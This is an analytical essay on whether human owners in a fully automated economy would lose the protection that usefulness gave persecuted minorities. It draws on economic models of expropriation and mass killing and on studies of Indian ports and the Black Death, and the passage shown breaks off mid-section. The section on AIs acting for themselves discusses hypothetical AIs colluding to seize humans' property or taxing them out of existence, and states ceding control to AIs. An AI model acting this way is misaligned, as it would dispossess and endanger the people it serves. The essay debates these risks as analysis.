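# Would human owners in an AI economy lose the protection that productive minorities had?

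## What is the argument that idle human owners would be unprotected?

If AI systems and robots come to do all the work in an economy, people might still own it and live on rent, dividends and interest. Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether such owners could keep their property, and one reason for doubt comes from the history of minorities. A group too weak to defend itself has sometimes lived in tolerable safety because the people around it profited from its work or trade, and would have hurt themselves by robbing it or driving it out. Human owners who did no work would be rich and weak, and they would lack this protection because nobody stronger would need them.

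### The setting

The argument assumes a fully automated economy, in which AIs and robots do every productive task better or more cheaply than people do. These tasks include managing companies, fighting wars and repairing the robots.

People in this economy would still hold titles to capital, which is everything productive apart from labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay on inequality after automation by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives examples including a barber's chair and scissors, microchips, housing in Kansas City and land in Montana. Until now, capital like this has mostly needed workers, and workers have needed it. The two are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Trammell and Patel explain this with hammers and hands. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, while hands are worth more where hammers are plentiful. So when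 the rich saved and bought more hammers, the return on each one fell and wages rose. In developed countries, the owners' share of national income has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

Groups of people can also be complementary. Farmers and the merchants who carry their grain to market depend on each other, and a productive minority's safety comes from the same kind of mutual dependence.

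If robots could do everything human hands do, production would no longer need human hands. Each new robot would stay useful however many there were already, and according to Trammell and Patel, the share of income going to the robots' owners would climb towards 100 percent. Everyone with a market income would then be a rentier, someone whose income comes from owning things rather than from work. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), compares humanity in this position to a landed aristocracy. The owners would be idle only in the sense that they had no role in production, and they might be very busy with gardens, children or chess.

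Many people would own almost nothing. About a quarter of Americans today have no wealth or owe more than they own, by Trammell and Patel's figures, and in 2022 some 42 percent held no shares. Once wages disappeared, these people would live on public payments or charity. The argument about idle owners concerns the others, who have wealth to lose.

The AIs would be more numerous and more capable than people. *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, gives some reasons to expect a wide gap in capability. A modern transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips, and nobody can enlarge a brain that way. Human owners could not defend a factory against such opponents. Their shares and deeds are records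 that have value only as long as whoever has the force to back them keeps doing so.

### The argument, step by step

1. Some groups that could not defend themselves were fairly safe because stronger neighbours gained from their work or trade.
2. Safety of this kind lasts only while harming the group would cost the stronger party something that the group supplies.
3. In a fully automated economy, idle human owners supply nothing that AIs and robots cannot supply better or more cheaply.
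4. Whoever took the owners' property would therefore give up nothing of value that the owners had been supplying.
5. So idle human owners would lack the protection that productive minorities had.

Idle owners supply capital, but the capital would stay useful if someone took it from them. When a mob drives a merchant out of town, the town loses the merchant's trade, contacts and the trust of suppliers in other towns. When a shareholder loses a share, the machines keep running for a new owner. The argument fails if idle owners supply something else that would disappear with them, on a large enough scale. For example, people might want some services only from other people, AIs might want human customers, or a government might want its subjects to regard it as legitimate. The argument also fails if usefulness never protected anyone much, which is a question for historians.

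Suppose every step is sound. The conclusion is still only that one protection has gone, and it doesn't follow that anyone would take anything. A little notation makes the gap visible. Let *G* be what a taker would gain from the property and *F* the cost of the force needed to get it. Let *S* be the value of whatever the victims supply and would stop supplying. Let *R* stand for every other cost, such as retaliation, the taker's own scruples, or the alarm of third parties who wonder whether they are next. Taking the property pays only if

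*G* > *F* + *S* + *R*.

The argument sets *S* to zero but does not determine *R*, which might be large. Many people today do no work and still keep their savings.

In the formula, a productive minority with modest property gave its neighbours a small *G* and a large *S*, so robbing it was not worthwhile. Idle owners who still held most of the world's capital would offer an enormous *G* and no *S*. Their protection would depend entirely on *F* and *R*, and *F* would be small against much stronger opponents.

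The harm at issue is expropriation, which means taking property without the owner's consent or full payment, by force or by law, as when a mob loots a shop or a government seizes a mine by decree. Taxes are a borderline case. Most people accept ordinary taxes as part of living under a state, but a tax can have the same effect as a seizure. In a 2026 forum exchange about AI and property, one participant suggested that AIs indifferent to humans could vote for taxes on land and materials so high that people could not afford to survive.

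### AIs acting for themselves

The owners might lose their property to a population of AIs with aims of their own, or to a human government whose AIs do exactly as it tells them.

Trammell and Patel forecast that the heirs of today's richest investors will own nearly everything. In *Dos Capital*, a reply from around New Year 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz says this forecast assumes, among other things, that everyone will respect private property forever and at unlimited scale, and he sees no reason to accept that assumption. If humans weren't losing their wealth fast enough in other ways, he would expect AIs to cooperate to take it while respecting one another's holdings. He says this has commonly happened to groups with much wealth and little power, but he names no cases.

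The rival view is that everyone relies on property law, whether or not they are productive. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* and in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that robbing even pure rentiers would endanger the AIs' own property.

In a forum discussion under MIRI's post, one participant argued that AIs would compete with each other inside a system of property rights, which would probably include as many parties as it could. Another cited pogroms (mob attacks on Jewish communities) and the enslavement of American Indians and Africans as counterexamples. This participant granted that property rights benefit a society as a whole, but argued that "gerrymandering the property schema to privilege one's own group is convergent", meaning that many different groups would find it in their interest. The group needs enough force and a clear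 marker separating members from outsiders, so that members can rob the outsiders without starting to fear each other. In the United States, slavery persisted into the mid-1800s alongside an otherwise strong rule of law. The line between AIs and humans would be at least as easy to draw.

The defender of property law had two replies. The first was that American law had never counted enslaved Africans as owners, whereas the law would already recognize humans as owners. This reply is weaker, because victims of pogroms also owned homes and shops, and mobs attacked them anyway. The second, which seems better, was that alliances don't follow likeness. Germans and Englishmen barely differed, yet they fought each other and each looked for allies among much more distant peoples. Similarly, a conflict need not divide humans from AIs just because they are easy to tell apart, and some AIs might do well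 by siding with human owners against other AIs.

Both examples are also awkward for the usefulness argument. Slaveholders wanted enslaved people for their work, which gave owners a reason to keep them alive but no reason to respect their freedom or let them hold property. Slavery shows that a society can keep property secure for insiders while shutting out a marked group for generations. It doesn't show that the group's uselessness was the cause, or that being useful would have helped.

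The same defender pointed to pensioners, disabled people and the rich who live off capital gains, and asked why the system doesn't strip them of everything today. Others in the discussion answered that people expect to grow old themselves, and that those who can't work often have relatives who can. Participants in the 2026 exchange added that the young could profit from a law that killed the retired and shared out their goods, but don't pass one because they hope to retire, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise against the accumulated power of the old. The sceptic said that in a world of "8 billion useless humans and 8 trillion AIs", only the difficulty of organising might still protect people, and AIs much smarter than us would not find it difficult for long. The reply was that "others could play the same trick on them", because members of a coalition that robs the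 useless learn how to rob each other. The strength of that reply depends on whether the AIs would see themselves as possible future victims, and nobody in the exchange had evidence on that.

### A state served by obedient AIs

Idle owners could lose their property even if AIs always obey the people who control them, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander argues that modern democracies look after ordinary people partly out of self-interest. National power depends on a strong economy, which benefits from an educated and fairly independent workforce, and such people end up demanding a vote and then a share. Cheap AI labour removes much of that pressure. Trammell and Patel add that a state or ruling elite with an obedient robot army could put down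 a revolt without any popular support.

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (Fernando Borretti, 2026) applies this argument to shareholders in particular. Borretti argues against a hope he sees among people who expect AI to take their jobs, that anyone who saves enough or acquires shares in a leading AI company will be safe. The argument assumes that AI can do all cognitive and physical work at least as well as people and more cheaply, and describes the resulting society as a pyramid. AIs and robots at the base do all the work. The state at the top holds the monopoly on violence, so it enforces property rights and can redefine them. Between them is a very thin layer of shareholders.

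Idle human owners would have no function in the economy or the state. The machines run the companies without their help, and officials who want something done can talk to the AIs directly. Old aristocracies at least provided army officers, but machines can now plan wars as well as fight them.

Then a war starts, and the government wants to requisition planes and factories. The owners sue. They have no army or economic weight, and their wealth consists of claims that the state enforces, so the state arrests them and takes their shares by changing entries in a database. The AI running a missile manufacturer now has generals and members of Congress on its board, and it continues building missiles.

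Borretti anticipates the best-known objection, that countries which respect property grow richer than countries which confiscate it. Borretti replies that this has been true because people create the wealth, and they stop working hard when they expect the state to rob them. Aligned AIs, in Borretti's comparison, would keep working like bees after their honey is taken. Trammell and Patel make a similar argument about redistribution, which they think should become easier after full automation because governments will no longer have to let people keep most of what they earn to encourage effort. The same change in incentives would therefore make it easier both to adopt a policy that many voters would welcome and to carry out the kind of seizure Borretti fears.

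The argument can be disputed at several points. Borretti calls the claim that the rich have little political power the crux of the disagreement and doubts that one post will persuade anyone of it. The investor Paul Graham, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries about the reverse, that the rich will tilt elections, buy pardons and buy up the news media. An obedient AI might also obey its owner instead of the government, and the wartime scenario works only if the AIs accept the government's new register of shareholders as deciding whom they serve. Borretti also allows that humans might keep some productive niche beside the AIs, which would make the argument's premise false.

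The bee analogy does not answer a further economic objection. Machines may work equally well for any owner, but investors choose where to put new money. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile after automation, because a robot factory needs no skilled local workers and can go almost anywhere. If investments returned 100 percent a year, and investors who had split their capital evenly between two countries sent all new money to one of them, that country would have twice as much as the other within a year. Owners would then have an outside option if a government mistreated them, and a state that seized their property would lose future factories to other countries.

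It is doubtful how far this protects them. The threat is of little use to an owner whose assets the state has already seized, and a government at war can close its borders to capital. It can also invest the seized profits itself, with the same AI advisers the owners used. Owners who have spread their property over several countries that are not at war have the best chance, but even they depend on some government being willing to honour a foreigner's claim.

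In Borretti's account, human leaders also lose control of the state. In a conflict between states, they are the slowest part of every decision. They have a fraction of the information their AIs have, and they need sleep. Governments that hand more decisions to AIs beat those that hand over fewer, until presidents and generals choose from options that AIs have drawn up. This last stage depends more on rivalry between states than the earlier stages do, and a durable peace could slow or stop it.

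## How does usefulness protect a group that cannot defend itself?

A stronger party that robs a weak group gets its property at once but loses what the group would have supplied year after year. Usefulness protects the group for as long as that future supply is worth more to the stronger party than the property.

### A lump sum against a yearly supply

Let *K* be the value of the assets that survive seizure, *c* the cost of seizing them, and *s* what the group supplies each year that would stop. Let *d* be the discount rate, which measures how strongly the stronger party prefers having something now to having it a year later. At a rate of 5 percent, 105 next year is worth 100 today. Someone who can earn 5 percent needs 100 in the bank to draw out 5 every year for ever, so a permanent flow of 5 is worth 100 to them. In general a permanent flow is worth *s*/*d*. Retaliation, scruples and the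 alarm of third parties made up *R* in the earlier formula. Leaving them aside for now, taking pays when

*K* − *c* > *s*/*d*.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a town could seize its merchants' warehouses, grain and coin, worth 60, at a cost of 10 in guards and broken doors. The net gain would be 50. The merchants are worth 5 a year to the town in tolls and cheaper goods. At a discount rate of 5 percent, keeping them is worth 100, twice the gain from robbing them. In a crisis the town needs money immediately, and its discount rate might jump to 20 percent. Keeping the merchants is then worth only 25, so they are in danger even though they are trading exactly as before.

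A substitute for the merchants can endanger them as much as a crisis can. If foreign traders could do most of the merchants' work, the town would lose only 1 a year without them, and keeping them would be worth 20 even at a discount rate of 5 percent. If *s* falls to zero, keeping them is worth nothing at any discount rate, and only *c* protects them. The town would then leave them alone only if robbing them cost at least 60.

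*K* covers only what the taker can use afterwards, so it includes the merchants' coin but not the trust of their suppliers. A group whose wealth is mostly contacts and skill has little to steal, but it becomes a better target as it accumulates land and silver. If the merchants' seizable property grew from 60 to more than 110 while they still supplied 5 a year, the town would gain by robbing them even in good times.

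Likewise, *s* includes only what nobody else would supply. *Economic Shocks, Inter-Ethnic Complementarities and Persecutions* uses the idea that easily replaced groups are in the most danger after a shock. It studies Jewish communities around the Black Death and draws on Saumitra Jha's work on Indian ports.

Protection also depends on how much of the group's value goes to the people deciding whether to rob it. The merchants may be worth 5 a year to the whole town but only 0.5 a year to a faction of their debtors. For that faction, keeping the merchants is worth 10 at the ordinary rate, so a robbery that hurts the town can still profit its organisers. The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) gives a general rule. A group that receives a given fraction of national income has reason to stop taking from others only when each extra dollar it takes costs the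 country the reciprocal of that fraction in dollars. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it can gain from a redistribution that costs society nearly a hundred times as much as the lobby wins.

### Rulers in a hurry

Olson wrote mainly about rulers, whom he compared to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other bandits out can collect more in the long run by taking only a share each year, which leaves people a reason to work. Olson's example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but suppressed bandits. His subjects apparently preferred this to being raided.

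A self-interested ruler protects people from murder and theft because they pay taxes, but can still treat them harshly. Olson expected such a ruler to raise taxes until any further increase would bring in less money. Usefulness therefore gives a group some safety, but not a large share of what it produces. That share depends more on the group's alternatives, such as whether it can move to a neighbouring kingdom.

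The settled bandit's restraint also depends on expecting to be there next year. Olson argued that an autocrat who cares only about getting through the coming year, which is the case of a very high *d*, gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. Promising not to confiscate doesn't solve the problem, because no judge above the autocrat can enforce the promise. A weak group is safe from seizure only if leaving it alone is worth more to the ruler than seizing its assets, in bad years as well as good ones.

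Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2013), in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, modelled why a medieval ruler might seize a commercial minority's property after a bad harvest. In the model, the ruler can either tax the minority every year, at the highest rate that still leaves it willing to trade, or seize what it owns and get nothing from it afterwards. When cold weather ruins the harvest and peasants fall below subsistence, they may rebel. A strong ruler can resist them, but a weak one has to buy them off and can hand out no more than the money obtained from the minority. If the yearly tax is too small but a seizure would raise enough, a weak ruler may seize the property to avoid being overthrown, even knowing that the minority is worth more in the long run.

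Data on 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 roughly fit the model. The published version of *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* reports that an unusually cold five-year period raised the chance of a persecution by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 2 percent, and that the effect was strongest in weak states and on poor soil. This is evidence that hardship made rulers or mobs more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence for the ruler's calculation, because hungry people looking for someone to blame would produce much the same figures.

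The comparison so far leaves out forced labour. If the stronger party can force the group to keep working, it can seize the group's property without losing the supply, and *s* drops out of the calculation even if the group is very useful. Field work and mining are fairly easy to compel, but long-distance credit is much harder because it rests on trust. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough above subsistence to be worth guarding, so being unproductive made people safer from enslavement.

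The discount rate also reflects what else a taker could do with the money. If investments in an automated economy returned 100 percent a year, as in Trammell and Patel's example of competing countries, a steady supply of 5 a year would be worth only 5 to someone choosing between it and a lump sum. Even people who still had something to offer would then be less protected, unless the value of their services grew along with the economy. A supply that starts at 5 and grows by 95 percent a year is worth 5/(1.00 − 0.95), or 100 again. So a small niche for human work would protect human owners' property much better if demand for it grew nearly as fast as the rest of the economy.

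### A government that gains from having fewer people

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010; revised version published 2015) contains the most developed model of this trade-off. It analyzes when a government could gain by reducing the size of a group within its own population. The model doesn't distinguish killing people from driving them out, since both reduce the group's numbers.

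Esteban and colleagues model a country with two groups, in which everybody works and produces the same amount. The government taxes this output and also receives rents, meaning income from natural resources such as oil. It pays out all this revenue to the two groups. The group out of power first decides whether to rebel. If it does, each side chooses how much to spend on fighting, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The winner controls the government, cuts the loser's share of the revenue as far as it can, and decides how many losers to remove. Esteban and colleagues solve the model backwards, starting with what a winner would do, because both sides foresee this when they decide how hard to fight.

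The winner cannot always cut the loser's share to zero. The loser may rebel again, foreign donors may insist on fair treatment, and some winners have democratic commitments. The model represents these limits with one number, λ, between 0 and 1. The loser's share must be at least λ times its share of the population. If λ is 1, everyone gets the same amount per head, and if λ is 0, the loser gets nothing.

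Let *A* be the number of people in the ruling group, *B* the number in the other group, and *N* the total. Let *T* be the taxes on work when everybody is present and *E* the resource rents. If the rulers remove *M* people, their own group receives

(1 − λ(*B* − *M*)/(*N* − *M*)) × (*T*(*N* − *M*)/*N* + *E*).

The first bracket is the ruling group's share of the revenue, which grows as the other group shrinks. The second is the revenue itself, which shrinks because fewer people pay tax. The rulers' own earnings from work are the same either way, so they don't affect the choice. Without rents, removing people never leaves the rulers better off. With rents, it can do so only if λ is greater than *T*/(*T* + *E*), the fraction of government revenue that comes from taxing work.

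The following invented example has 60 people in the ruling group and 40 in the other.

| Situation | Taxes on work | Resource rents | λ | Rulers receive if nobody goes | Rulers receive if all 40 go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 0.6 | 76 | 80 |
| Less oil | 50 | 10 | 0.6 | 45.6 | 40 |
| Workers twice as productive | 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 114 | 110 |
| War halves output | 25 | 50 | 0.6 | 57 | 65 |
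| Weaker guarantee | 50 | 50 | 0.3 | 88 | 80 |

At the starting point, the rulers gain by getting rid of everyone in the other group. With less oil, they lose by it, because they have less oil to keep for themselves and the taxes they give up matter more. They also lose by it when productivity is higher. In both cases, the weaker group's usefulness as a source of taxes protects it.

War can destroy that protection. If fighting ruins farms and workshops but leaves the oil wells working, the people are worth less to whoever wins, while the oil rents are worth as much as before. In the table, halving output doubles the gain from expulsion from 4 to 8. A group could therefore be safe before a civil war and in danger after it, even if the other side's hatred had not changed.

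The rulers also do best by removing either no one or as many people as they can. Removing 5 people from the starting point lowers the rulers' total from 76 to 75.9, removing 10 brings it back to 76, and further removals raise it to as much as 80. The rulers lose the same amount of tax with each person removed, but the extra share of the rents gets larger as the population falls. A government that kills for this reason therefore has no cause to stop early unless outsiders stop it. The model includes a limit beyond which foreign powers would intervene. If that limit were 30 removals, a ruling group of 60 would still gain, getting 77.7 instead of 76. A ruling group of 40 facing a group of 60 would fall from 64 to 63.1, so it would not attack. Esteban and colleagues conclude that in an unequally divided country only the larger group may be willing to commit massacres, and that the smaller one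 fights harder because defeat would be worse for it. Where the groups are nearly equal, either both are willing or neither is, and the threat makes both fight harder.

### When a guarantee makes things worse

The last row of the table shows that guaranteeing the weaker group a larger share can put it in more danger. When the group is sure of only 0.3 of an equal share, the rulers get 88 by keeping everyone and 80 by expelling the group. Doubling the guarantee to 0.6 makes expulsion profitable. A government has no need to kill a minority if it can discriminate by paying its members little, but killing them saves money if it must pay each of them a fair amount. Esteban and colleagues warned that, for this reason, outside pressure on a bad regime to treat a minority better could fuel massacres.

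A guaranteed share can give rulers a reason to kill only if the guarantee is binding and protects people's share without protecting their lives. The same guarantee would not do this harm if it came with a credible threat to intervene at the first killings. It also matters that the claim grows with the number of claimants. If the group's share were fixed whatever its size, the rulers would have no reason to remove some of its members, though they might still want to remove all of them. In a later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016) argued that nobody can judge minimum standards for defeated minorities, or threats to intervene, without looking at the country's economic structure and social divisions.

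### What the record of mass killings supports

Between 1960 and 2000, mass killings accompanied 50 of 152 civil wars and none of 23 wars between states. Esteban and colleagues attribute the difference to who has a claim on the budget. The losers of a civil war still live in the country and have to get something, while a defeated foreign population gets nothing from the victor's treasury. A rival explanation is that an army fighting guerrillas may attack civilians for military reasons, because guerrillas live among them and depend on their support. Other researchers found mass killing more likely where guerrillas were strong and popular.

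The model's main example is Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began mass killings in 2003. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million people fled, out of a population of some 6.5 million. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer at the time. Elections seemed to be approaching, which would have made a group's size matter more. Productivity was very low, and it was becoming clear that other countries would hesitate to intervene. All of these factors fit the model, but one case chosen to illustrate a theory is a weak test of it.

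The broader tests compare countries and also follow ethnic groups over time to see which ones become victims. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) reports that both kinds of data confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds. An earlier version, from 2010, also re-examined the common finding that autocracies kill more. Autocracy was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis accounted for the tendency of killings to continue from one year to the next and for some unmeasured differences.

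Oil is an imperfect measure of whether a government needs its people, because it also pays for weapons and gives rebels something to fight over. Research on how armed groups get their money gives more direct evidence. Hoeffler's *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* surveys statistical studies covering many countries and finds that governments and rebels who rely on civilians for resources are less likely to commit atrocities against them. Those with money from foreign governments or natural resources depend less on civilians and are more dangerous to them.

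Some evidence fits this explanation less well. If low productivity were the main danger, the poorest countries should face the highest risk, but one earlier study found the highest risk at middle levels of income. Cambodia, Stalin's Soviet Union and China during the Cultural Revolution had mass killings without an armed opposition. These governments controlled most of the economy and lived off their people's work, so by killing people their leaders destroyed part of their own income. People's usefulness probably influences how often governments kill, but it doesn't restrain every ruler.

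### Idle owners in the model

Esteban and colleagues define resource rents broadly, as all public revenue that needs little labour to produce. In a fully automated economy, that would be nearly all revenue, because robot factories would produce it with little labour, as oil wells do, and taxes on human work would fall towards zero. Removal is profitable for the rulers when λ exceeds the fraction of revenue that comes from taxing work, so it would then be profitable for any guarantee above zero. In the example, with 100 in rents and no taxes on work, the rulers would receive 76 if everyone stayed and 100 if the other group were removed.

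Work also protects large populations from small ruling groups, and this protection would disappear too in an AI economy. If the starting example had a ruling group of 5 and a subject population of 95, the rulers would have to remove more than 92 people before they gained anything, because they live largely on taxes. Without taxes on work, they would gain from the first removal. This is relevant to the case where a few people control a state served by obedient AIs.

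The model predicts even less protection for property, because the winner always cuts the losers' share of the rents to the minimum, however productive they are. Their usefulness protects their lives and leaves them their after-tax earnings. Idle owners would have no earnings, only the kind of income that the winner redistributes. If a ruler could cancel their claims completely, λ would be zero and the ruler would have no financial reason to harm them further, except perhaps to take the land and energy they used. Expropriation therefore need not lead to killing.

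The model fits poorly in one important respect. It has two groups, each acting as a single body, and one already controls the government before anyone decides whom to rob or kill. If AIs ever came to hold power, they might be millions of systems working for competing firms and states, none of them in control. With only two groups, there is no third party to be alarmed by a seizure, so the model leaves out that part of *R*. The rents in the model also belong to the government from the start. Esteban and colleagues expected private rents to make only minor differences, but for shareholders much depends on whether anyone can cancel their titles without also weakening everyone else's.

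## Did usefulness protect minorities in practice?

If usefulness protects weak groups, a minority should have been safer in towns that depended on it more. Researchers have tested this by comparing towns in several places and periods, including Germany after the Reformation and the Russian Empire. The two studies most relevant to idle owners are about Muslims in South Asian ports and Jews in European towns during the Black Death.

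### Services that nobody could copy or seize

Mobs and governments have repeatedly attacked trading minorities, including the Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, asks why Hindus and Muslims got on much better in India's old ports.

Jha's model has two groups in a town, locals and outsiders with connections elsewhere. In each period everyone decides whether to stay, whether to produce something to trade, and whether to attack anyone. If the two groups sell the same things, a strong local who attacks an outsider takes the victim's property and also scares off a competitor. Weak locals make poorer targets because they have nowhere else to go, so they stay and keep competing. If the groups sell different things that each needs, an attack later hurts the attacker, because the outsiders leave and the goods that only they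 could bring become scarce and expensive.

Complementarity of this kind keeps the peace only if the locals can't cheaply copy the outsiders' service or take it by force, and if the town has a peaceful way to share the gains from trade. A small group with no competitors can charge high prices and grow rich, and in a crisis the locals may care more about that wealth than about next year's trade. The outsiders' threat to leave must also be credible, since the town loses no trade by attacking people who have to keep trading there. *Trading for peace* (Jha 2018) describes a partial substitute for groups that can't leave, which is to hold back some of their work if it is hard to supervise.

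Most of what idle owners have fails Jha's test. Wealth, machines and land can make a group useful to its neighbours, but an attacker can take them and keep using them. Skills are safer because nobody can steal them, though other people can learn them. Trading networks are the safest because they consist of relationships, and a rival network is of little use until it is large.

Muslim merchants in the medieval Indian Ocean met all the conditions. The Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, created the world's largest textile market, which non-Muslims could not enter. Hindu merchants could copy an overland trade route by dividing it into short stages, but they could not do this with an ocean crossing. Any Muslim could join the trade, including recent converts and pilgrims who sold goods to pay for the journey, so Muslim merchants competed with one another and the townspeople got better prices.

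Some people at the time saw the connection between a minority's usefulness and its protection. Writing in 1528 about the ports of Malabar, in south-western India, the Muslim cleric Zayn al-Din al-Malibari attributed the towns' growth to Muslim trade. The local chiefs were not Muslims, and Muslims were less than a tenth of the population, yet the chiefs refrained from oppressing them. Further north, a Muslim army from Afghanistan had sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath in 1026. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted land in the neighbouring port to a Muslim trader from Hormuz, knowing that a Muslim colony would bring taxes and prosperity.

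### Riots in the former ports

The Portuguese reached the Indian Ocean in 1498, the Dutch and English followed, and by the early eighteenth century Muslims no longer dominated its trade. Jha counted Hindu-Muslim riots from 1850 to 1950. About 10 percent of the 59 medieval ports had at least one, against about 40 percent of other towns. After adjusting for geography, the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed, both of which are usually associated with more violence.

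Muslim merchants might have chosen towns that were already peaceful. To test this, Jha used natural inlets along the old coastline. Ships needed shelter from the monsoon, so a town near an inlet was more likely to become a port, but the inlet itself is unlikely to have made people more tolerant. Jha compared towns that became ports because they had an inlet with similar towns that lacked one. The comparison suggested that ports had two to four fewer riots, although two of the six versions were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Every version also suggested that ports were less likely to have any riot at all, but only one of these estimates was statistically significant, and only by a lenient standard.

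The gap between 10 and 40 percent partly reflects location, because coastal towns were evidently calmer than inland ones whether or not Muslims had traded there. Among 53 towns that had a natural harbour but never became medieval ports, nine (17 percent) had a riot, compared with six of the 59 ports. But when Jha used only towns within 100 kilometres of the sea, the estimates still put the ports about 19 percentage points below the rest.

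By 1901, river silt had made 13 of India's medieval ports inaccessible to overseas shipping. These towns were roughly as calm as the other medieval ports, so the calm did not depend on ships still coming in. When Jha compares towns within the same province, the silted ports still had fewer riots, but there are only 13 of them, so the estimated effect on the chance of having any riot is too imprecise to rule out zero. The seaports of 1907 were no calmer than other towns, so being a seaport was not enough by itself to keep a town calm.

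The rest of the pattern fits the theory fairly well. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy what Muslim merchants did, had more riots than average. So did towns where the Mughal emperors had set up mints. These towns had been rich, but Jha argues that Hindus and Muslims there competed for the same patrons.

The claim that seizable assets such as physical capital give no lasting protection comes from the model, and the data support it only indirectly. Jha compares towns where Muslims had a service that was hard to copy with towns where they did not, but doesn't compare Muslims who owned land or workshops with Muslims who had networks.

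Jha's riot figures are also better evidence about how neighbours treated each other than about whether rulers seized property. His source counted violent confrontations between the two communities, whoever started them, and for most of the period the British ruled or supervised the towns and enforced property titles.

### How the calm outlasted the trade

The riot data begin about a century and a half after Muslims lost their dominance of overseas trade. By then the original reason for tolerating them had gone, yet the old ports still had fewer than half as many riots as similar towns between 1950 and 1995. This is the most encouraging finding for idle owners, because it suggests that institutions can form while a group is useful and last after it stops being useful.

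Jha found several of these institutions. Merchant guilds and interfaith bodies organised boycotts and joint petitions when a powerful person threatened either community. Muslim traders paid for waterworks and sometimes for Hindu temples. Hindus and Muslims went into business together. These arrangements were hard to undo because anyone who tried would have had to act against the wishes of many others.

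The Bohras are the best-documented case. They descend from Gujarati Hindus who began converting to Ismaili Islam in the eleventh century, and their name comes from a word for trading. Their leadership left Ahmadabad around 1657 to escape religious persecution. From then until the First World War, it was usually based in a former medieval port, most often Surat. The Bohras have endowed clinics that treat outsiders as well as members, and they help victims of disasters and riots whatever their religion. Their religious leader steers members towards particular trades. One Bohra told an ethnographer about a brother whose hardware shop in Mombasa was failing. The brother asked the leader for permission to sell food, but the leader refused, so he stayed in hardware.

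Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles from Surat, has about the same proportion of Muslims. Its Hindu and Muslim weavers had worked for the same patrons. Its residents lived in 356 walled enclosures and barred the gates at night. When riots broke out across Gujarat in 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of violence and more than 324 deaths. Gujarat's medieval ports were 25 percentage points less likely to have a riot than similar towns.

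A 2005 survey of Indian households suggests that this contrast is general. In towns within districts run from a medieval port, Muslims were about 18 percent of the population but close to 40 percent of small traders, and they were about as wealthy on average as their neighbours. Muslims in other towns were poorer than their neighbours, and they were about 7 percentage points more likely than Muslims in the port districts to say their neighbourhood had a lot of conflict.

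The same evidence weakens the comparison with idle owners. Many Muslims in the old ports no longer dominated ocean trade, but they had stayed useful by moving into shopkeeping, hardware, silver thread and diamond cutting, often in trades that Hindus avoided. What survived was partly this habit of finding new ways to be complementary, and owners would have no new trade to move into if machines could do everything better. They could copy the gifts, the clinics and the joint ventures, but they would fund them from property that a stronger party could take all of. The gifts would therefore protect them only if people had other reasons to keep the arrangement going.

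The protection also faded. By 1995 a majority of the medieval ports had had at least one riot, and several had their first after 1980, as Hindu nationalism grew as a political force. This doesn't show that institutions must decay once a group stops being useful, because the ports also faced new political pressures. Two or three centuries of protection is a long time for any political arrangement, but it may not be long enough for owners who hope to live on dividends indefinitely.

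Jha's results suggest that such institutions matter most where minorities have less political support. The ports' advantage in avoiding riots was greatest where Muslims had ruled for less time and had less state support. Each century less of Muslim rule was associated with a further drop of about 8 percentage points in the chance of a riot. After independence, the ports' advantage was also larger near elections, particularly in states with little party competition, where politicians needed Muslim votes less.

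Jha describes a similar case in Ottoman Salonica, where Jews expelled from Spain brought connections to the Atlantic trade and arrived in large enough numbers to compete with one another. Four centuries of peaceful coexistence followed. VoxDev (2026) reports evidence from colonial Peru that a history of exchange between ethnic groups can sustain cooperation and local trade over the long run. Jha also contrasts most South Asian traders in East Africa, whose networks were closed to others, with the Ismailis, who refused to pay bribes and spent money on public services instead. Bribery is risky because a ruler who lives off protection money has a reason to allow an occasional pogrom, so that the minority keeps paying.

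### Jews in the Black Death

The Black Death killed about 40 percent of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352, and a rumour spread that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, assembled death rates for 124 towns that had a Jewish community when the plague arrived. People killed or expelled Jews in 58 of those towns. Fifty-three towns had a pogrom, 13 had an expulsion, and some had both.

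A catastrophe on this scale could make a town more or less likely to attack its Jews. It gave people someone to blame, and it may have made them care less about the future, like the rising discount rate in the merchants' example. But trade and credit were also collapsing, and the town had fewer people to keep them going. Most Jews who worked with Christians in this period were moneylenders, because the Church restricted lending at interest by Christians. If their services became harder to replace as others died, a town would lose more each year by attacking them. Jedwab and colleagues call the two forces scapegoating and complementarities.

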